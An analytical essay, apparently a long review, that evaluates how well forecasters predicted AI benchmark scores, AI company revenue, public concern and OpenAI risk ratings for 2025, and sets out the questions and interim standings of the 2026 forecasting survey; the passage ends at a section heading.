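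| Question | Survey median | Early Metaculus median (forecasters) | Late Metaculus estimate | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.0 (4) | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 79.8% (5) | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% (8) | 82.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% (10) | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% (15) | 42.4% | 40.7% |

The early Metaculus medians were closer to the actual scores than the survey's on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld, but further off on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their average error on the four benchmarks scored in percentages was 9.9 points, nearly the same as the survey's 10.1. Most of the Metaculus error came from FrontierMath, where the median of the fifteen forecasters was 25 points too high.

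This is a draw, but not a very informative one, because the early medians are undated snapshots and some may include forecasts made after the survey closed, with the benefit of later news. With so few people, one new forecast could also move a median by several points. A snapshot of Metaculus' AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, from when it had three to five forecasters per question, put FrontierMath at 14% and OSWorld at 52.3%. The small crowd looks much too cautious or much too bold about FrontierMath, depending on the week you choose.

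Most of the relevant scores were public by the time of the late estimates, so these are not year-ahead forecasts. They were within two points of the resolved score on all four percentage benchmarks. On RE-Bench, however, the late estimate from 16 forecasters was 0.93, further from the resolved 1.13 than the early median had been. The forecasters may have doubted that anyone would publish a higher score on all seven tasks, and the organisers did have to rely on a result that covered five.

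A third group, ten members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, offers a better-timed comparison. They answered two of the benchmark questions in a private Metaculus group that closed on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the survey. Their median in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) was 94.2%, about 13 points too high, and they put only a quarter of their probability below 90.5%. On RE-Bench they expected 1.45, compared with the survey's 1.1 and the result of 1.13. The survey's respondents were bullish, but this group was more bullish and did clearly worse on these two questions.

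### Revenue grew twice as far as expected

The students underestimated revenue, however. Nine of them forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and their median was $18.2 billion (Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2025). The survey's median was $16 billion, and an early median from seven forecasters on the main Metaculus question was $15.7 billion. The organisers resolved the question at $30.4 billion. All three medians were $12 billion to $15 billion too low, although the groups had disagreed by 14 points about SWE-bench Verified.

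Misreading "annualized" as the year's total, as Ajeya Cotra did, probably lowered some forecasts, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the median was too low. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so the median of $16 billion would have been an excellent forecast of that total. However, when Epoch AI read the 33 written rationales, it found nine that clearly referred to annualized revenue, two that clearly referred to the full year, and 22 that could have meant either.

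The outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion contributed more to the error. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone totaled about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion. By this estimate, the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. Epoch AI attributes less of the miss to it, because many rationales assumed the total would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

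The rest of the miss came from revenue growth speeding up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Respondents who multiplied by about three were therefore assuming that 2024's growth rate would continue. That was sensible, and perhaps even bold, because growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. Anthropic was the largest exception to this pattern, with revenue growing from $1 billion to $9 billion in a single year.

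Respondents had one good clue that $16 billion was too low. The survey's notes, as Binksmith and colleagues reproduced them, included OpenAI's projection that it would earn $11.6 billion in 2025. They also included a comment that this implied a higher annualized figure by December, but not how much higher. If OpenAI's annualized revenue had started the year at $5.5 billion and risen in a straight line, it would have had to reach about $17.7 billion by the end of the year to meet the projection, which is more than the median forecast for all three companies combined. Respondents may have discounted the projection because companies often make optimistic ones, or they may not have worked out what it implied.

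The $30.4 billion used to resolve the question is approximate. You and Bye explain that when customers buy models through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic records the full amount. The combined total is therefore somewhat larger than it would be if both companies used OpenAI's method. Because xAI had bought the social network X, the organisers also had to estimate how much of its revenue came from AI. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of $14 billion.

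### Public concern hardly moved

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from less than 0.5%. The organisers resolved the question at 0.625%, so concern rose by about a tenth as much as predicted.

For comparison, Binksmith and colleagues listed topics that 2% of Gallup's respondents named in April 2025, which included education, crime and race relations. Abortion, terrorism and taxes were at 1%. A forecast of 2% therefore meant expecting people to name technology as often as some of the most familiar subjects in American politics within a year. Some people with much higher forecasts thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would cause a surge of concern. Epoch AI thinks the forecasts reflect technologists'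 habit of overestimating the importance of technology, but it also suspects that many people just picked a small round number.

The second explanation is probably closer to the truth for most respondents. Such a small quantity is hard to forecast or even measure well. In a poll of a thousand people, 0.625% is about six people and 2% is twenty, a difference of only a dozen or so. The result also depends on which months are averaged. Cotra gives the figure for December 2025 alone as 1%, which would cut the error from about 1.4 points to one. Respondents were too high by either measure.

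### OpenAI's risk ratings

The four questions on OpenAI's risk ratings asked for probabilities, so an answer could be more or less accurate but not simply right or wrong. The median respondent gave the following chances that OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025:

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
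| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved |

The first two questions resolved early. Before OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, it had rated Deep Research as medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini as medium on autonomy. Respondents had favored the correct outcome on both, though without much confidence.

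CBRN was the clear miss. Under OpenAI's old framework, a model reached the high level if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents had argued against the first possibility, and it thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give that much help to non-experts, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 does. OpenAI had warned early in the year that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

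The Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The median respondent scored 0.16 on cybersecurity, 0.12 on autonomy and 0.49 on CBRN. The average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

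This average depends entirely on the CBRN ruling, which the organisers had said in May 2025 they would be unable to make. Without it, the average for the two remaining questions would be 0.14, which is respectable. Two or three resolved questions are too few to show whether respondents were good or bad at forecasting risk.

### Are benchmarks easier to forecast than real-world effects?

Overall, Epoch AI judges that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on risks and real-world effects. It suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on those effects, and recommends collecting more.

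The survey's largest proportional underprediction was for revenue, where the forecast was about half the actual figure, but the contrast with benchmarks is less clear than it looks. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no upper limit. Those who forecast FrontierMath before o3 expected only a quarter of the eventual score, so if the survey had closed in mid-December 2024, its largest proportional underprediction would have been on a benchmark.

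Poor data is a good explanation for the error in the revenue forecast. It also fits Cybench, the least accurate benchmark forecast, where respondents again saw an outdated starting figure and had little past data. This suggests that the quality of the available data affects accuracy more than whether a question is about a benchmark or the wider world. The public concern forecast fits this explanation less well, because Gallup had published monthly figures for years and respondents still expected more than three times the actual result.

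Risk ratings are an odd measure of real-world effects. OpenAI bases them on tests, much like benchmark scores, and a model can receive a high rating without anyone having misused it. On the other two measures, revenue and public concern, respondents erred in opposite directions, so they didn't generally overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on the world.

Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. The support seems weaker than that, because revenue is the only one of the eleven questions that comes close to measuring how useful people find AI, and a group with short timelines predicted about half of what the companies earned.

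## Whether experts forecast better than other respondents

The organisers of the 2025 survey planned to compare the accuracy of AI experts and non-experts, but they don't seem to have published the result, so it is unknown whether experience in AI helped. The organisers and Epoch AI did find that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Five well-known forecasters finished in the top tenth of the leaderboard, but they are a poor guide to experts in general, because respondents chose whether to show their names.

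### Years of experience as a measure of expertise

The survey asked respondents how many years of professional or academic experience they had in AI, but the organisers did not test their expertise or check their answers, which were optional. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the background questions would help them understand who had forecast best. They planned to compare AI experts to non-experts, people with short timelines to those with long ones, and people who thought AI very risky to those who didn't. They also plotted the forecasts on each question by experience group, but most of the questions were still open, so there was no way to tell which group was more accurate.

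The organisers seem to have since published only the comparison by timelines. Comparing respondents by experience should take little extra work, because the organisers have everyone's answers and scores.

A comparison of accuracy by years of experience would be hard to interpret, though, because years in the field are only a rough guide to how much someone knows about these benchmarks. A researcher who has spent ten years on image recognition would count as more experienced than a second-year doctoral student who tests language models every day, but the student may well know more about SWE-bench Verified. Hardly anyone had long experience with some of the benchmarks, since Cybench was three months old when the survey opened and FrontierMath was only a few weeks old. Even the analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review of the survey gave o3's score on FrontierMath too much weight.

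Only about 15% of respondents reported more than five years of experience in AI, which would be roughly 60 of the 413 people on the leaderboard.

### What a leaderboard score measured

Eli Lifland chose the scoring method, but neither Epoch AI nor the AI Futures Project explains the formula in its write-up. Epoch AI reports that scores ran from around −6 to 2, with higher being better. The average was close to zero both for people who expected HLMI by 2030 and for people who expected it later. Zero therefore probably represents a typical respondent, which would mean the score measures how someone did compared with everyone else. The lopsided range suggests that very bad forecasts lowered scores more than very good ones could raise them.

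The organisers never resolved the question on persuasion, so at most ten of the eleven questions counted. They evidently scored questions beyond the five on benchmarks, because the AI Futures Project compares its staff's performance with other forecasters' on public concern as well as on benchmarks.

The missing formula matters because reasonable scoring rules can rank the same people differently. Suppose one forecaster misses by 10 points on each of two benchmarks, while a second is exactly right on one and misses by 18 points on the other. The second has the lower average error, at 9 points instead of 10. But many scoring rules square each error before averaging, which gives large misses more weight. Under such a rule the first forecaster does better, with an average squared error of 100 compared with 162.

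Skipped questions raise a similar problem, because every question was optional and many people skipped some. If the organisers averaged each person's scores over the questions they answered, someone who made one lucky forecast could outrank someone who did well on ten. If they summed the scores and counted skipped questions as zero, people who answered more questions were more likely to finish near the top or the bottom. It is also unclear whether the optional 80% credible intervals affected the score. If they did, a narrow interval that missed the result could have lowered a person's score a lot.

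The leaderboard still has some use, because someone who finished in the top few would probably have done well under most sensible scoring rules. But small differences in rank mean little, and nobody outside the project can check how much they depend on the formula.

### People who expected HLMI by 2030

On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030. Their average score was +0.059, compared with −0.014, and their median was +0.088, compared with +0.023. Epoch AI ran a t-test on the difference in averages and got a p-value of 0.39. If the two groups were really equally accurate, random differences between people would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

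The groups may still have differed in accuracy. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the gap of 0.073, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.24, where positive numbers mean that people with later dates were more accurate.

If each group had about 200 members, the standard error implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.85. A random person with a later date would then beat a random person with an earlier one about 52% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 47% to 58%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, when they clearly have a long tail of bad results. Still, it suggests that the test can rule out a large advantage for either group in 2025, but not a modest advantage for people with later dates.

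Given the same spread, and with only about 60 people in the more experienced group, their average would have to be about 0.23 higher than everyone else's for the difference to be statistically significant. This is equivalent to an experienced respondent winning about 58% of such contests. A comparison by experience could miss a smaller advantage.

A bigger limitation, which more respondents wouldn't fix, is that the t-test treats people as the source of chance variation, but everyone was forecasting the same five scores. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, so their accuracy depended on how fast AI progressed in 2025. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. If Cybench had resolved at 62% and the other scores had stayed the same, people who expected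 HLMI later would probably have looked clearly more accurate. The test therefore can't show which group would be more accurate over many years.

It also did not compare people who expect HLMI soon with real sceptics. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the group with later dates expected it between 2031 and 2040. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, would have been in the later group when his median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031.

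People can also have long timelines because they doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence of how close HLMI is. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away. Someone who agrees with Erdil could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still have no reason to change their mind about HLMI.

### Five well-known names near the top

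Five people whose ranks are public did very well:

| Forecaster | Rank among all 413 | Rank among those who forecast before or after o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | 1st or 2nd of 138 before |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 after |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | 12th of 275 after |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 after |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 before |

The AI Futures Project gave both ranks for its staff members Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo, and Cotra's and Wildeford's second ranks can be worked out from those. Only two early respondents finished in the top sixteen, both in the top ten. Cotra was one of the two, so Wildeford must have been a late respondent. Kokotajlo's 41st place is more impressive than it looks, because he forecast without knowing about o3 and still finished in the top 6% of respondents who didn't know about it.

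These five respondents weren't picked at random. If they had been, the chance that all of them would be in the top 41 of 413 would be about one in 130,000. If fifty well-known people with no special skill had taken part, about five of them would have finished in the top tenth by luck. Those five would have had the most reason to show their names, and writers would have had the most reason to mention them. Epoch AI gives the ranks of Cotra and Wildeford as examples of respondents with serious credentials, but not the rank of Ryan Greenblatt, who had also posted his forecasts. This omission may mean nothing, but it shows why a list of successful names can't replace the average of a group chosen in advance.

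The results of the AI Futures Project's staff are harder to dismiss, because there are fewer people to choose from. If ten of them had taken part with no more skill than anyone else, the chance of at least three finishing in the top tenth would be about 7%, assuming their results were independent. Colleagues share information and views, so their results probably weren't independent, and the true chance would be higher.

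Besides Cybench, the staff did particularly well on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who expected everything about AI to move quickly would have done badly on that question. This is some evidence that the staff had good judgement about particular questions as well as a generally bullish outlook, though it rests on only two questions.

Wildeford regularly places near the top in forecasting competitions, Cotra studies AI forecasting, and the AI Futures Project forecasts AI for a living. If they have an advantage, it may come from practice at forecasting rather than years spent in AI. These results therefore don't show that AI experts, as defined by the survey's experience question, forecast better.

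### How Cotra came third with large errors

Ajeya Cotra ranked near the top but still got a lot wrong, as her review of her own forecasts shows. She judged that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks, overestimating nearly all of them except FrontierMath, and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She had also expected public concern to rise somewhat more than it did, and thought she had done fine on OpenAI's risk ratings.

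She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" this question, but the median forecast was $16 billion, so she was slightly closer than the typical respondent. If the leaderboard compared respondents with each other, her error of more than $13 billion would have hurt her standing little or not at all.

The outdated starting figure for revenue also explains some of Cotra's error. If she had applied the same growth multiple to Epoch AI's later estimate, she would have forecast about $23 billion, which she would have considered only somewhat too low.

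People who overpredicted could also be more accurate than most on benchmarks where most forecasts were too low. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and even a forecast of 100% would have been only 18 points too high, so anyone who overpredicted was more accurate than the median. On OSWorld, where the median forecast was 60%, any forecast from 60% to 85% would have been at least as accurate. Cotra could therefore have been too bullish, as she describes herself, and still have beaten most people on both benchmarks.

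Cotra placed third under the organisers' scoring rule, which is even more impressive because she forecast before o3. But her rank doesn't show that her forecasts were close to the results, and one good year doesn't guarantee another. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that her forecast for AI's performance on long software tasks in 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

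### Lifland's forecasts

Lifland also forecast, but he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he helped run the survey. A few weeks before the end of 2025, he provisionally assessed his forecasts in an online discussion. He thought progress had been somewhat slower than he had predicted. Scores were lower than he had forecast on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, higher on Cybench and about right on OSWorld. His worst benchmark forecast was for RE-Bench. Revenue was higher than he had predicted, and public concern was lower.

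Four of these errors were in the same direction as the median respondent's. Lifland was too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern and too low on Cybench and revenue. He had helped write the questions and knew the background notes as well as anyone, so this is a small sign that experts and other respondents were often wrong for the same reasons. Outdated starting scores and unusually fast revenue growth that year would have misled both.

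He kept his name off the leaderboard, so he couldn't gain publicly from his own rulings, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the rulings favoured him. The RE-Bench ruling, at least, doesn't look self-serving. His forecast was too high, and resolving the question above 1.13 would have reduced his largest benchmark error. He could have argued for a higher figure, since Epoch AI thought it plausible that untested models would have beaten that score.

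### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares experts with skilled generalists more directly, using an earlier tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more. Domain experts gave the results that actually happened a probability of 21.4% on the MATH benchmark, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, compared with the superforecasters' 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Experts also gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%. On climate technology, however, domain experts' higher expectations made them less accurate. Hydrogen made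 with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to advance quickly.

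The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about long-term catastrophic risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The 2025 survey's organisers had planned a similar comparison by risk.

The clearest gap in the tournament was between its participants and a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That gap is probably weak evidence about the 27% of the 2025 survey's respondents who had no experience in AI. They had found a specialist survey, read technical notes on benchmarks and volunteered forecasts, so they were much more like the tournament's participants than like the public.

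## The 2026 survey: what it asks and where its questions stand

The second AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026 and asks about the end of 2026, so the organisers can't score it until the year is over. Two of its main questions use measures with no fixed maximum. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The other is the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. By September 2026 the best ECI score was 167, two points below Ajeya Cotra's December forecast of 169. AI companies' revenue had nearly reached her year-end forecast by August and will very probably pass it. The question on METR's time horizon may be hard to resolve, because by May the best model was at the limit of what METR could measure.

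### What the second survey asks

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey together again, and respondents could again skip any question. The AI Futures Project invited people to forecast benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people get work done. The questions include these five:

| Subject | What respondents forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
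| General capabilities | The highest ECI score that Epoch AI has reported |
| Software engineering | The doubling time of METR's time horizon |
| Revenue | AI companies' revenue |
| Uplift | How much AI speeds up developers' work |
| Public opinion | The balance of Americans who think AI does more good than harm, in a YouGov poll |

Manifold hosts copies of the questions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the YouGov poll, along with the organisers' rules. Eli Lifland again has the final say on resolutions. If the organisers run a survey about the end of 2027, it will probably be open in January, as the first two were.

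The organisers don't seem to have explained why they changed the questions, but results on some of the old benchmarks, notably Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, were getting close to the maximum score. When the record is already above 80%, forecasts for the following year can't differ by much, and a small error in the benchmark can determine who was right. The new questions on uplift and opinion also fit Epoch AI's call, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, for better data on real-world effects.

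The rules still limit what an AI system may spend. To find the limit, the organisers rank a benchmark's problems by what a human would charge to solve them. If the AI solves 60% of the problems, they add up the human cost of the cheapest 60%, then add the highest cost in that group once for every problem the AI failed. Suppose ten problems would cost a human $10, $20, $30, up to $100. An AI that solves six could spend $210 for the cheapest six plus four times $60 for the failures, or $450. This calculation makes sense for one benchmark with a fixed list of problems, but it would be very laborious for an index built from dozens of benchmarks. The organisers will presumably accept Epoch AI's published score for the index unless something looks badly wrong.

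### Forecasts that can stand in for the median

The organisers published the first survey's medians in May 2025, about four months after it closed. The 2026 survey's respondent count and median forecasts don't seem to be public yet. Manifold's prices give some idea of what people expected, but its traders are a different, smaller group who could keep trading as news came in.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts on 14 January 2026, eleven days before the new survey closed. She didn't present them as her answers to it, though they cover similar ground:

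| Measure | Level when she forecast | Her median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 154 | 169 | 167 (September) |
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $105 billion without xAI (August) |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

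In January 2026 the ECI combined 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates it by fitting a statistical model to the known scores, which estimates how capable each AI system is and how hard each benchmark is. Suppose all recent systems score at least 95% on an easy benchmark and about 5% on a hard one. A new system that scores 97% on the first and 40% on the second will get a much higher ECI, almost entirely because of the hard benchmark. The index can therefore keep rising after systems reach the maximum score on some benchmarks, as long as they can still improve on others or Epoch AI adds harder ones.

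ECI units are abstract, but an ECI forecast implies a score on each benchmark. Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, roughly twice the record at the end of 2025. She expected the actual score to be closer to 80%, because progress tends to slow near a benchmark's ceiling. Even 80% would have been very hard to reach before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's faulty problems.

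Cotra forecast 169 by assuming that the recent trend would continue. The record was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a somewhat higher score. On 25 March 2026, the market's prices implied a 62% chance of a final score of at least 170, and by 19 April this had risen to 73%. The implied median was about 172 in March and 174 in April.

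A larger group, 143 forecasters on Metaculus, expected the best ECI score to reach 164 by 30 April, but it reached only 159. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The record had risen five points between Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 and the end of April, then eight more in the next four months. Over the whole period it rose at about 16 points a year, almost exactly the pace Cotra had assumed.

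Another four months at that pace would take the record to about 172, slightly above Cotra's median and slightly below the traders'. But the record rises only when a company releases a better model and Epoch AI tests it, so it could easily still be 167 on 31 December.

Epoch AI can also change the index. It re-estimates the scores as results come in, and it may add benchmarks or revise old ones, as it did with FrontierMath. Under the survey's rules, the organisers use the most recent official scores at the end of the year. If those scores are no longer comparable with the old ones, Lifland may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. He may also count a model released in 2026 that Epoch AI tests only after the year ends, so the answer might not be settled on 1 January.

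These provisions are sensible but leave some room for dispute. A revision that moved every model's score by three points would matter little to anyone studying the trend, but it could determine whether 169 or 172 was the better forecast.

### How to calculate a doubling time

METR gives models software tasks and compares their success rates with how long each task takes a human expert who is new to the project. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, so METR expects it to succeed on about half of the tasks that take such an expert that long.

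The survey asks how fast the record time horizon is doubling. A trader's comment on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* describes the method, apparently from the survey's notes. The calculation uses only frontier models, meaning those that had the longest horizon of any model when they came out. The organisers take the frontier models from the twelve months up to the newest one's release, plot the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope.

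If the record rose steadily from 5 hours to 20 over twelve months, it would double twice, for a doubling time of six months. With a doubling time of three months, it would double four times in a year, from 5 hours to 80.

Under this method, the twelve months end with the newest frontier model, not with the calendar year. According to the trader, if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the answer would have been 3.7 months, based on seven models from the preceding year. Most of the models used to answer a question about 2026 would then have come from 2025.

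METR also updated its measure, to Time Horizon 1.1, four days after the survey closed. The new version gave longer horizons for models from late 2025, and as another trader pointed out, a higher starting point makes later growth look slower. The survey's rules allow for updates like this. The organisers will use a new version of METR's task set if it is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are about as hard as before.

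In early March, about a month after Opus 4.6 came out, Manifold's traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and an 18% chance to one under three. They gave a nearly 30% chance to one of four and a half months or more, so they agreed little on whether the recent pace would last.

### When METR runs out of long tasks

Cotra forecast 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she went higher because growth might have sped up. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low, because METR, where she now worked, had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out (review on Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

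She didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, she found it hard to believe that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

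In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, probably around 40 hours in reality. The measurement problem she expected only in a fast year had arrived by May, though this doesn't prove that her original forecast of 24 hours was too low.

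In an informal poll posted on Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, METR's staff gave on average a 68% chance that the record time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. These figures assumed that METR would still be reporting something like its current measure, and the staff put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60%.

A result of "at least 16 hours" is awkward for the survey because you can't fit a line through a lower bound. Suppose the record was two hours a year before the newest model. Using only those two points, the doubling time is four months if the new model's horizon is 16 hours (three doublings) and 2.4 months if it is 64 hours (five doublings). That difference is larger than most of the disagreement among Manifold's traders, and METR can't tell which figure is right with its current tasks.

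The organisers could treat 16 hours as the true value, which would probably understate growth. They could leave out Mythos Preview and any later models that METR can't measure, but the answer would then reflect the pace of an earlier period. They could also make their own estimate. Manifold's rules cover a successor task set but not lower bounds, so Lifland would have to use his judgement. The cleanest solution would be for METR to release longer tasks, though Cotra suspected that her colleagues would struggle to make them fast enough. Traders seem to have been more hopeful. On 16 June, those on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* put the chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours during the year at 96%.

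The 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, is easier to measure than the 50% horizon because it is much shorter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. These forecasts imply a little over one doubling in eight months, far slower than the pace Manifold's traders expected for the 50% horizon. The two horizons may grow at different rates, but a gap this large suggests that the institute's panel was more cautious.

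Cotra also questioned whether time horizons still mean much beyond a few weeks of work. People can usefully divide a month-long project but not an hour of debugging, where each step depends on the one before, and most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one agent might plan a huge project and hand out the pieces to others, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without the agents becoming much better at any one piece. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. That may be a better measure, but it would hardly count as a clear successor under the survey's rules, because a task's length would mean something different.

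### Revenue, developers' work and public opinion

Cotra underestimated revenue for 2025 and has very likely done so again for 2026. She called her forecast of $110 billion roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her estimate of growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the end of 2025. If they kept adding the same amount each month, they would end the year at $140 billion to $150 billion. If they kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach about $200 billion. Both totals are well inside Cotra's range of $60 billion at the 20th percentile to $300 billion at the 80th.

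xAI should make little difference to the total. You and Bye put its annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025, before SpaceX bought the company. The purchase may make xAI's revenue harder to separate out, but even a large error would be small next to $100 billion.

The speed-up from AI is much harder to measure. An earlier METR experiment found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but METR (2026) called the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the experiment probably understates the speed-up.

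Other estimates vary widely. The AI Futures Project puts the result of METR's study at 1.04 to 1.2 times normal speed, while Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is 2 and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 averaged 4. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it looked at, perhaps because they knew that developers had overestimated their gains before. Value also differs from speed, since AI can let someone take on extra work that wasn't worth much. For now, estimates depend more on the method used than on a year of progress, so forecasting uplift largely means forecasting what a particular study or survey will report.

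Public opinion is easier to measure, but the result also depends on the wording. The survey measures it as the share of Americans in YouGov's latest poll of 2026 who think AI's benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite. A YouGov question on whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative would also count. If YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year, the question resolves as ambiguous.

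The last result before the survey was −11 points, according to a trader on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks in*. On 19 April the market's prices implied about a 60% chance that the final result would be below −10. Cotra started from a different poll, by the political analyst David Shor, in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points, and she forecast +4 for a similar poll at the end of 2026. The two polls' baselines differ by about 15 points, so her +4 can't be compared with forecasts for the survey's question. She also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's December 2026 poll, up from 1% a year earlier.

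### Cotra's forecasts about particular tasks

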